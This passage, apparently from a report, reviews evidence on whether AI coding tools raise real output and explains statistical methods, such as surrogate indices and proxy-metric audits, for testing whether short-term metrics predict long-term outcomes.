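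The results for lines of code and releases also come from different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made releases before adoption. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 developers, compared with 17,180 for lines.

Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but by only 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and 0.2% for Codex, and neither of the last two gains is distinguishable from zero. Lines changed still rose by 471% for the Copilot agent and 793% for Codex. Different kinds of developers may have chosen each product, so the difference in releases doesn't prove that Claude Code is the better tool.

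Nobody assigned the tools at random, and people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To see how much this timing matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of the 109% gain measured for AI could therefore come from timing, but probably not most of it.

### How a bottleneck shrinks a gain

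Suppose a company's developers submit 40 changes a week, and its reviewers can check 50. An AI tool doubles submissions to 80, so a dashboard that counts submitted changes would show a gain of 100%. But the reviewers can still check only 50 a week, so approved changes rise from 40 to 50, a gain of 25%, and the review queue grows by 30 every week.

Demirer and colleagues describe this effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor *G*, and the effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

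(0.75 × *G*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised the number of lines changed by 228%, so *G* starts at 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 1.54, a predicted rise of 54% in files changed. Applying it again to 1.54 gives the prediction for commits, and so on.

| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
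| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

Even if autocomplete produced an unlimited number of lines, the gain in releases predicted by the formula would rise only from 9.1% to just under 9.5%, because human work at the later stages would still limit releases.

The fit is not strong proof of the theory, because the researchers chose two values to match five measurements. They call the model highly stylised and present the values as suggestive. The model also assumes that people don't shift their effort to the stage where work is piling up, though a sensible company would want them to.

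Interactive agents did better at the middle stages than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents also helping with later work, such as summarising changes for reviewers. Future tools could reduce the bottleneck further. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies in the meantime to move people and money to merging, releasing and maintaining software, among other steps.

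A bottleneck of this kind can explain why a gain shrinks, but not why an outcome gets worse, because in the model more code never reduces the number of releases. Releases would fall only if the extra code also did damage, for instance by making a project harder to change, as in He and colleagues' second model.

Gains shrank in this way before agents arrived. In the earlier research that He and colleagues review, small controlled experiments with completion tools found productivity gains of 21% to 56%, but one study of whole projects found only 6.5% more accepted pull requests.

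### More apps, but no more use of them

Because a release matters to a company only if somebody uses it, Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in app stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before agents were common. On Google Play, the number of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

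Use of new apps did not grow with their supply. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads from the first three months after launch. The totals were roughly flat on Apple's store and Google Play, and continued to fall on Chrome. These figures cover only new apps, so we can't tell from them whether people spent more time on apps overall.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give. The data cannot separate these explanations. Users may also need more than three months to discover some good apps. There is no comparison group, so other changes in the market could have affected both supply and use.

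Demirer and colleagues also report that new apps are now less likely to find even a small audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. They conclude that the extra apps have not given people products better suited to their tastes. This goes too far, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. At these rates, if the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, those with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Total use could stay flat while spreading over more apps, and some users might be better off.

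### METR's slowdown and its revision

In February 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) revised the most widely quoted evidence that AI tools slow programmers down. The original trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

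A company that used its staff's estimates of hours saved as a proxy would have recorded a gain in this trial, while the more direct measure, time per task, showed a loss. But time per task does not measure the value of the finished software. The trial also tested tools from early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

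METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25 of 100 hours. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the trial includes only six tasks, and the measured saving is 5 of 60 hours, or 8% instead of 25%.

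Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI.

METR now thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025. It bases this on conversations with participants and on the probable direction of the bias in its data, which it calls very weak evidence about the size of the change. The developers' enthusiasm doesn't prove that they are faster, because the first group was enthusiastic too. But some developers now give up paid work to avoid programming without AI, which is stronger evidence than a favourable survey answer.

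### Saving time by checking less

The reviewers in the bottleneck example could clear their queue by approving all 80 changes without reading them properly. The company would then ship twice as much, but more mistakes would reach its customers. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of a company's "2x mandate", describes the pressure that tempts reviewers to do this.

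*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on reviewers who trust AI too much. The reviewers checked drafts of client briefs and could look up the figures. The drafter's true error rate was 30%. When reviewers were told this, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs.

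Too much trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The experiment's prompt set the cost of a wrong figure at 600 minutes of later work, so the average cost per draft was

0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes

The net loss was 114 minutes per draft, although a dashboard of review time would have shown a saving. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong figure takes 600 minutes to put right, which nobody measured in a real firm. If it took less than about 95 minutes, checking less would have saved time overall.

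Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors they missed came from not checking those lines rather than from a lack of skill. A company could therefore learn something by tracking how many lines reviewers look up as well as how long they spend on each review.

Sometimes the drafts are good enough to use unchecked. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that a company claim this only after about 3/*q* careful audits of the same kind of task find no errors, where *q* is the error rate it can tolerate. That means 60 audits for a tolerable rate of 5% and 300 for 1%. If the true error rate were *q*, that many audits would all be clean only about 5% of the time.

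### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example outside software. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of all customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, that they were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

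In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again while continuing to use its AI assistant.

All of this comes from Klarna, which had reasons to impress investors with its savings and later to reassure customers about its service. The early figures included satisfaction and repeat enquiries as well as speed. But they covered a single month, and an average satisfaction score can hide poor service in the few difficult cases where customers most need help. The later statements don't quantify the drop in quality or show whether it cost Klarna more than the assistant saved, so profit may have risen less than expected, stayed level or fallen.

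### Smaller gain, no gain or loss

The table sorts the results by what happened to the later or more direct measure.

| Evidence | Tools | Later or more direct measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | Autocomplete from 2022, interactive agents from 2025 | 30% more releases, against 180% more commits with all tools | Smaller gain |
| Demirer and colleagues, app stores | Any, mainly since 2025 | Early use of new apps flat or falling | No gain |
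| He and colleagues, speed | Cursor, 2024–2025 | No significant gain after two months | No lasting gain |
| He and colleagues, code quality | Cursor, 2024–2025 | More warnings and complexity | Probable loss, though one method disagrees |
| METR, first trial | Tools of early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Loss of time |
| METR, second trial | Agents of late 2025 | Probably faster | Gain of unknown size |
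| *Counting the Bandages* | AI drafts in an experiment | 114 minutes lost per draft | Loss, at an assumed cost |
| Klarna's statements | Customer-service assistant, 2024 | Lower quality, no figure for the effect on profit | Cannot be sorted |

None of these studies measured a company's profit, and a team can produce more and still lose money. Suppose a team's releases earn €1 million a year, and an agent raises that by €200,000. If the agent and the extra review it requires cost €250,000 a year, the company loses €50,000 even though the team ships more software.

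## How can a proxy be tested against the outcome it stands for?

A company that treats extra releases as a sign of extra profit needs evidence that releases predict profit. Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, and medical statisticians developed the first formal test of a proxy.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than those with steady ones. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, and many prescribed them expecting fewer patients to die. Irregular beats were a convenient proxy because a portable monitor could count them in a day, while a study of deaths meant following many patients for a long time.

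The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose irregular heartbeats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. In 1989 they stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on a placebo (3.5%).

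The drugs had reduced the proxy, a count of mild irregular heartbeats, in every patient who entered the comparison, but they more than doubled the death rate. The usual explanation is that they caused fatal heart rhythm disturbances in some patients, which the proxy did not predict.

### Why correlation is not enough

Irregular beats were linked to death, but a damaged heart can cause both. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have badly damaged hearts that beat irregularly, and 10% of these patients die within a year. The other 500 have steady hearts, and 2% of them die. A drug that steadies all 1,000 hearts without repairing any damage leaves the number of deaths at 50 + 10 = 60. An analyst who relied on the correlation would have forecast 2% of 1,000, or 20 deaths.

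Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter criterion. As *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes it, once you know the value of a patient's surrogate, knowing whether the patient was treated must not help you predict the outcome any better. Patients with equally steady hearts should therefore be equally likely to die, whether or not they took the drug.

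The drugs in CAST failed this test. Patients on the drugs had fewer irregular heartbeats than patients on a placebo, yet more of them died. Unless irregular heartbeats protect people, the drugs must have affected deaths in some way that the count of irregular beats did not measure.

### The surrogate index

A single measure seldom captures every way a change affects an outcome. Smaller school classes, for instance, might raise pupils' later earnings by improving their mathematics, language and social skills, but a mathematics test would measure only the first. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome, which they call a surrogate index. A streaming service could use such an index to predict from a two-week experiment how a change will affect retention after six months.

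1. Analysts take past data on users whose six-month retention they already know, and fit a model that predicts it from the users' first two weeks.
2. They run the experiment for two weeks and use the model to predict six-month retention for every user in both groups.
3. They subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the group that received the change.

In symbols, *Y* is the outcome, *S* the short-term measures, and *X* whatever the analysts knew about users beforehand, such as their age. *P* records whether a user belongs to the experiment (E) or to the past, observational data (O). The index is the expected outcome in the past data:

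μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, *P* = O]

When the model is linear, the method needs only multiplication and addition. Suppose past data link each extra point in mathematics to 0.3 percentage points more pupils finishing school, and each extra point in reading to 0.2. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 5, the index predicts that the share of pupils finishing school will rise by 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.2 percentage points.

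Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had run as an experiment in four places. They set aside the long-term results from one of them, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from short-term results there and past data from the other three. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they came close to the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than direct measurement would have given. The test was favourable because all four places had run the same programme. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have already matched long-term results for a given kind of programme.

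### Three assumptions

The index gives the true effect if three assumptions hold. Below, *W* is 1 for users who receive the change and 0 for the others. *Y*(1) is the outcome a user would have with the change, and *Y*(0) is the outcome without it. *S*(1) and *S*(0) are defined in the same way. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- Unconfoundedness: among similar users, who receives the change has nothing to do with how they would respond. *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, *P* = E. Random assignment guarantees this.
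- Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion: the change tells you nothing about the outcome beyond what the short-term measures already tell you. *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *P* = E.
- Comparability: the same short-term behaviour implies the same outcome in the experiment as in the past data. *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*.

The past data must also include users like those in the experiment, or the model has to guess.

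Athey and colleagues prove that analysts cannot refute these assumptions with the data used to build an index. The experiment records who received the change, but the outcome appears only in past data, which do not record the change. Surrogacy concerns the relationship between the change and the outcome, so analysts can check it only in an experiment that runs until they can measure the outcome.

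### A nudge that breaks the index

Suppose that in the streaming service's past data, each extra "like" is associated with a 0.5 percentage point increase in retention. A new nudge gets one user in five to like one more song, which adds 0.2 likes per user. The index therefore predicts a gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points. But the association exists only because keen listeners both like more songs and stay longer. The nudge doesn't make anyone keener, so its true effect on retention is zero.

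Comparing users with ten likes shows which assumption failed. In the control group, all ten likes came from the user's own enthusiasm. In the nudged group, some of these users would have given only nine without the nudge, so on average the group is slightly less keen and about 0.1 points less likely to stay. This gap violates surrogacy and equals the index's error. Comparability fails too, because users with ten likes were slightly more likely to stay in the past data than in the experiment.

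The same prediction of +0.1 can hide any of three results:

- If each like really does raise retention, but only by 0.1 points, the true gain is 0.02 points. The service gets a fifth of what it expected.
- If likes only mark out keen listeners, the gain is zero.
- If likes have no effect and the nudge also irritates people enough to lower retention by 0.05 points, the service loses users.

In the first of these, the nudge affects the outcome only through likes, yet the index is still wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that if something unobserved, such as enthusiasm, affects both the short-term measure and the outcome, an index will overestimate effects even when they all occur through the measure. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another way to address the same weakness.

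A bigger experiment would only make the wrong answer more precise, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concern from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. An index often gives much narrower margins of error than the outcome itself would, but those margins don't account for hidden common causes. The paper also cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. Methods based on past behaviour, some of them elaborate, often misjudged the long-term effects that the experiment measured, and sometimes got the sign wrong.

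Using more measures can reduce the problem. Athey and colleagues imagine a shop whose past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked often went on to buy. If the shop then runs a clickbait advertisement, it gets clicks from people who aren't interested, and an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Adding time spent on the shop's site would probably make the index more accurate, because people who feel tricked tend to leave.

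### Counting agreements and reversals

Companies that run thousands of experiments can test a proxy without the assumptions of the surrogate index. They collect past experiments that measured both the proxy and the north star metric, and count how often the two agreed. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) explains the count with a made-up set of 554 A/B tests. A metric counts as positive or negative if its measured change is more than twice its standard error, and as neutral otherwise.

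| | North star negative | North star neutral | North star positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy negative | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| Proxy neutral | 10 | 300 | 8 |
| Proxy positive | 2 | 85 | 34 |

The proxy and the north star agreed on a clear direction in 20 + 34 = 54 tests and pointed in opposite directions in 2 + 5 = 7. The proxy score subtracts the reversals from the agreements and divides by the number of tests in which the north star moved clearly, here 79:

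(54 − 7) ÷ 79 ≈ 0.59

A perfect proxy would score 1, but the score excludes the largest group of doubtful cases. The proxy moved clearly in 236 tests, and in 175 of those the north star was neutral. Some of these 175 changes probably had real effects too small to show up in the north star, and others probably moved only the proxy. The table doesn't show which are which, and a team that launches on the proxy will launch both kinds.

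Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed 307 real A/B tests of a large recommendation system to compare three candidate proxies and a weighted combination of them. Sensitivity here means the share of tests in which a metric clearly changed.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Combination | 18% | 0.67 |

Metric 2 reacted six times as often as metric 1 but was much less reliable. The combination was as reliable as metric 1 and three times as sensitive.

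### Sensitivity against accuracy

Which proxy is best depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

"True correlation" is the correlation between experiments' effects on the two metrics, with noise removed. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9, but its noise has eight times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.9 ÷ √9 = 0.30. Proxy B has a true correlation of 0.5, but its noise and true effects have equal variance, so its quality is 0.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.35, and B is the better choice. With eight times as many users, the noise variance falls to an eighth, which raises A's quality to 0.64 and B's to 0.47, so A becomes the better choice. A company that uses the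 same proxy for small and large tests will therefore sometimes use the worse one.

The combination had a quality of 0.30 in the 307 tests. If true effects follow a normal distribution around zero, a proxy of quality *q* has the same sign as the true effect with probability ½ + arcsin(*q*) ÷ π, which is about 60% here. That is little better than a coin toss, but it covers every change, including many whose effects are too small to matter, and clear movements are much more reliable.

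Zito and colleagues saw the same trade-off among 70 metrics and then searched for weighted combinations of metrics that best balanced sensitivity and accuracy. They call a combination Pareto optimal if no other is more sensitive without being less accurate, or more accurate without being less sensitive. The search produces a range of such combinations, and people have to choose one.

Zito and colleagues built their proxy from 300 experiments of 30 days each, using daily active users as the north-star metric, and then checked it on more than 500 related experiments from the following six months. When the long-term north star moved clearly, the proxy also moved clearly in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the north star's early value. The proxy never moved clearly in the opposite direction. In other analyses, the researchers saw such reversals in fewer than 1% of experiments.

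Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, ran a similar audit at the short-video company ShareChat. They counted each metric's false alarms in experiments where both groups got the same version, its misses in experiments with large changes, and its sign errors in experiments where the better version was known. Three familiar metrics, including time spent, made no sign errors, and using them together reduced misses by 35% compared with daily active users alone. The researchers picked these three partly because they had made no sign errors, so that record is weaker evidence about future experiments than it would be for metrics picked in advance.

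### Noise that the proxy and the outcome share

These counts can make a proxy look better than it is, because random assignment never makes two groups exactly equal. If the group with the new version happens to contain a few more keen users, it will show more clicks and higher retention even if the new version does nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, these chance differences make clicks and retention appear to rise and fall together, and the analysts may take the pattern as proof that clicks are a good proxy.

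Tripuraneni and colleagues show how strong the illusion can be with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on the proxy and the north star had a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2. The noise had a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation an analyst would see is

(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) ÷ (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.53

In this example, a weak proxy looks fairly good because seven-eighths of its apparent agreement with the north-star metric is noise. The researchers call the example exaggerated, but in their real experiments the noise in many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the north-star metric.

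Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to expose the problem. Analysts take real user data and randomly reshuffle which users count as having received the change. These placebo experiments have no true effects, so any relationship between proxy and outcome across them comes from shared noise.

Analysts can remove the noise by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and on the north star in the other. Both halves received the same change, so the true effects are the same in both, but a surplus of keen users in one half doesn't affect the measurement in the other. In the simulated example, the covariance across the halves would be about 0.002, the true figure, instead of 0.016. However, each half has fewer users, so the estimates are noisier. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead estimate the noise within each experiment and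 subtract it, which uses all the data but relies on a model of how effects are distributed.

Zito and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measure does not reliably separate shared noise from shared effects. It compares early and late behaviour in the same experiment, so a group that started with too many keen users would probably score well on both. The near absence of reversals in their later experiments is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the proxy tracks true effects.

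### Netflix's tests

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published check of a surrogate index. It covered 1,098 test arms (versions under test) at Netflix, used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect on day 63, and compared the conclusions drawn from the predicted and measured effects. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

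That figure sounds better than it is. For tests that the day-63 results would have approved for launch, the paper's summary gives two further figures, 79% and 65%, and calls both recall. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit existing proxies, reads the 79% as precision, meaning the share of the index's launches that the day-63 results confirmed. The 65% would then be the share of worthwhile launches that the index found. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arms deserve a launch. The index would approve 82 arms, 65 of them correctly and 17 by mistake, and would miss 35 that deserved a launch. It would therefore disagree with the day-63 results in 52 cases and agree in about 95%, but a rule that never launched anything would agree in 90%.

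The prediction was also easy because the index used earlier values of the same outcome, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate. Such a measure is often hard to beat, according to the workshop's participants. Its success is no evidence for proxies such as clicks or likes, which measure something different from the outcome. The 63-day period is also much shorter than the year over which annual profit is measured.

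Netflix has also chosen a proxy by estimating how much the company would have gained by following it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* estimates the total gain in the north star metric that different launch rules would have produced over 123 past tests. The 2025 paper reports that a new proxy outperformed the old one, and that Netflix adopted it and has since calculated it for 257 tests. This approach suits a company better than a correlation does, because a proxy that misjudges trivial changes can still produce a good total gain if it is right about important ones.

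### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a company can already see the north star at the end of an experiment, but the figure is noisy. Teams then have to decide which metric to believe if the two disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends a weighted average of their estimated effects:

blend = *a* × effect on proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on north star

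The best weight *a* grows with the quality of the proxy and shrinks as the experiment gets larger. In an infinitely large experiment it would be zero, because noise would no longer be a reason to use a proxy.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms. The north star metric was plays, and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive. In tests with fewer than about 2 million users per arm, clicks should get all the weight. At the typical size of 5 million users per arm, clicks got 52% and plays 48%. At 25 million users per arm, plays got about 90%. Suppose a test shows clicks up by 0.4% and plays down by 0.2%. With the typical weights, the blend is 0.52 × 0.4 − 0.48 × 0.2 ≈ +0.11. With the weights for 25 million users per arm, it is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.14, and the team would reject the change.

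Chou's simulations also show that, as experiments got larger, a proxy-only rule approved a greater proportion of the changes that had no effect on the north star. Such a change can still affect the proxy, and a larger experiment detects that effect more reliably. Adding users, which companies usually do to avoid mistakes, therefore makes this rule more likely to approve a useless change.

The expected gains from blending at Netflix were calculated from Chou's model, not measured in launches. The north star in this case could also be measured in a test of normal length. When the outcome is next year's profit, there is no outcome data to blend with the proxy until next year.

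### Does the evidence hold once teams aim at the proxy?

Most of the workshop's experts were not very worried about effects that change sign over time. They thought such reversals were rare and overrepresented in the published literature because they make better stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite Kohavi's team at Microsoft, which reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. They also admit that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, especially when the effects are obviously bad, so the long tests that remain are not typical.

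Schultzberg doesn't dispute that a proxy can predict the outcome well in past tests, but argues that the relationship no longer applies once a team designs changes to raise the proxy. A like is informative when it comes from a listener who has found a song worth keeping, but when the team is trying to produce likes, the count measures how good the team is at getting them. Schultzberg accepts that aiming at likes should work if likes cause retention and a change affects retention only through likes. But few companies can establish this, and the effect might fade once a user has liked hundreds of songs.

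Both views can be right, because they describe different mixtures of changes. Suppose a proxy gives the correct decision for 98% of changes that improve the music and 50% of changes that merely prompt people to like it. If 5% of past changes were prompts, the proxy was right in 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 96% of tests. The company adopts the proxy, teams learn which changes raise it, and prompts grow to half of all changes. The proxy is now right 74% of the time, although its accuracy on each kind of change is the same as before.

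The methods of Zito and of Tripuraneni assume that future experiments come from the same population as past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their data. The workshop's participants mostly agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same class, and one gave an example close to Schultzberg's. Past tests might show that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60. A team could then send users a notification every 7 days, which would raise the first number and break its link with the second.

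The best evidence that a proxy doesn't fail soon after teams adopt it comes from Zito and colleagues, whose 500 later experiments ran after the company had started to use the new proxy. If teams had immediately begun to exploit it, some reversals should have appeared. But six months is a short time for habits to change, and the paper doesn't report how many changes were designed to improve the proxy. A proxy made of several metrics, one of them the north star's early value, is also harder to exploit than a count of likes. Schultzberg's evidence, from unpublished tests in which the north star barely moved, suggests wasted effort more than harm. None of these sources compares the same proxy's record on changes designed to improve it with its record on other changes, which would do much to settle the matter.

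### When a system trains on the proxy

Engineers may move a button for many reasons, but a recommender with likes in its reward selects actions because they raise likes. Every new version of the recommender is therefore the kind of change that Schultzberg warns about. If a proxy has tracked the outcome well on changes that people designed for other reasons, that is weak evidence that it will make a good reward.

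The workshop's list of exceptions also supports this, since reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and prices. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users for whom the company switched off some of the ranking rules that favoured quality, including one against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. The ranking system that Pandey describes made a similar shift by itself, through its training on clicks.

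*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target, judging them by revenue over 18 months. Rules trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, though they showed no sign of doing worse. A rule trained on a surrogate index did beat existing practice. It also performed about as well as a rule trained on the actual 18-month revenue, but the paper notes that this comparison had little statistical power.

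A better proxy can thus make a better reward. Zito and colleagues likewise found several metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow for their proxy, and added them to the company's machine-learning systems. They say several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience, but give no figures.

An index can still be exploited because it is a formula. Schultzberg describes teams that raise likes by 15%, watch a model's forecast of customers' lifetime value climb, and declare success even though they have only moved one of the model's inputs. A system that trains on such a forecast has far more opportunities to do this than a team. Schultzberg suggests tracking the inputs separately and being suspicious if only one rises. The workshop's experts preferred simple indices because people need to be able to explain why an index moved.

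The most relevant test of a reward varies how strongly the system optimises it. In an invented example, a streaming service's past experiments link each 1% rise in likes to a 0.1-point rise in retention. The service then trains three versions of its recommender, which give likes a low, medium or high weight, and compares each with a version that gives them no weight.

| Weight on likes | Change in likes | Predicted change in retention | Measured change in retention |
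|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2% | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Medium | +4% | +0.4 points | +0.3 points |
| High | +8% | +0.8 points | −0.1 points |

The three versions show that the proxy tracks the outcome at first, then stops tracking it somewhere between a 4% and an 8% rise in likes. The service would have concluded that the proxy was sound if it had tested only the low weight, and would have dropped a signal that is useful in moderation if it had tested only the high one.

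### How often to check again

Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five to six months and recommend checking it against users who have not received the launches it approved. Spotify often keeps 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a test. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate based on old notification experiments goes out of date as notifications change, but they give no interval for updating it. None of these sources tests how quickly a proxy decays, so the five-to-six-month interval is only one company's practice.

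For a system that keeps learning, it makes more sense to recheck the proxy whenever its relationship to the outcome is likely to have changed than to check on a fixed schedule. Cursor's coding agent goes through a training cycle in about five hours, which would allow more than 850 versions between two checks six months apart. The relationship is likely to have changed when engineers add the proxy to the reward or increase its weight, when the system gains a new kind of action, or when the proxy moves further than it did in any experiment used to validate it.

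The number of long experiments available limits how much each check can show. An index estimated only from experiments needs at least as many long ones as it has components, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many companies have too few. Even if 60 experiments had clear long-term results and none showed a reversal, the true reversal rate could still be about 5%. A company that completes ten such experiments a year would need six years to collect them, and by then the oldest would come from a system it no longer runs.

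## How can the outcome be measured while the system is running?

Past experiments can't show what the current system is doing to the outcome, so a company also has to measure the outcome on the system it runs now. That takes far more people and time than measuring a proxy. The rule of thumb from the stock-ordering example gives the number needed in each group:

*n* = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

Suppose a team wants to detect a 3-point change in a coding assistant's acceptance rate of 30%. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so each group needs 16 × 0.21 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700 suggestions. The company also wants to detect a 0.8-point fall in a yearly renewal rate of 80%. The variance is 0.16, so each group needs 16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.008² = 40,000 customers, and the team must wait a year for the result. If a million customers pay €100 a year each, that fall costs the company €800,000.

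In practice, 3,700 suggestions per group is too few, because one user's responses are not independent. The average user in GitHub's 2022 study saw 1,872 suggestions in four weeks, so two such users would fill a group, and the result would mostly describe them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of suggestions per user and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same user. If ρ is 0.05, the factor is about 95, and each group needs about 190 users. Many companies can find 380 programmers for four weeks, far more than have 80,000 customers to follow for a year.

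Several designs can measure the outcome anyway, and each suits a different kind of effect.

| Design | What chance decides | What analysts compare | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout | Which users stay on the old version | Old and new version over months | Slow harm, fading gains | Some users miss any improvement |
| Post-period test | Which users get the new version for a while | Both groups on the same version afterwards | Habits that the new version taught | A long wait for the result |
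| Switchback | Which periods get the new version | Periods with and without it | Quick effects where users affect each other | Effects spill into the next period |
| Regional holdout | Which regions get the new version | Regions with and without it | Effects that spread within a region | Few units, so wide margins of error |
| Outcome audit | Which decisions people check | Recorded and true results | Errors in the record | Staff time for every case |

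### Long-running holdouts

According to Schultzberg, Spotify's 90/10 split between the new and old versions lets analysts measure retention at, for example, six weeks. Six-week retention is still a proxy for long-term retention, but a much closer one than likes.

An uneven split needs more users in total than an even one, but few users miss the improvement. To detect the 0.8-point fall in renewals, a 90/10 design needs about 22,000 customers in the holdout and 200,000 on the new version. Holding back 10% of users for six weeks forgoes about 0.1 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.2% of a year's gain, compared with 10% if the holdout lasts all year. The company also has to keep the old version working for the holdout.

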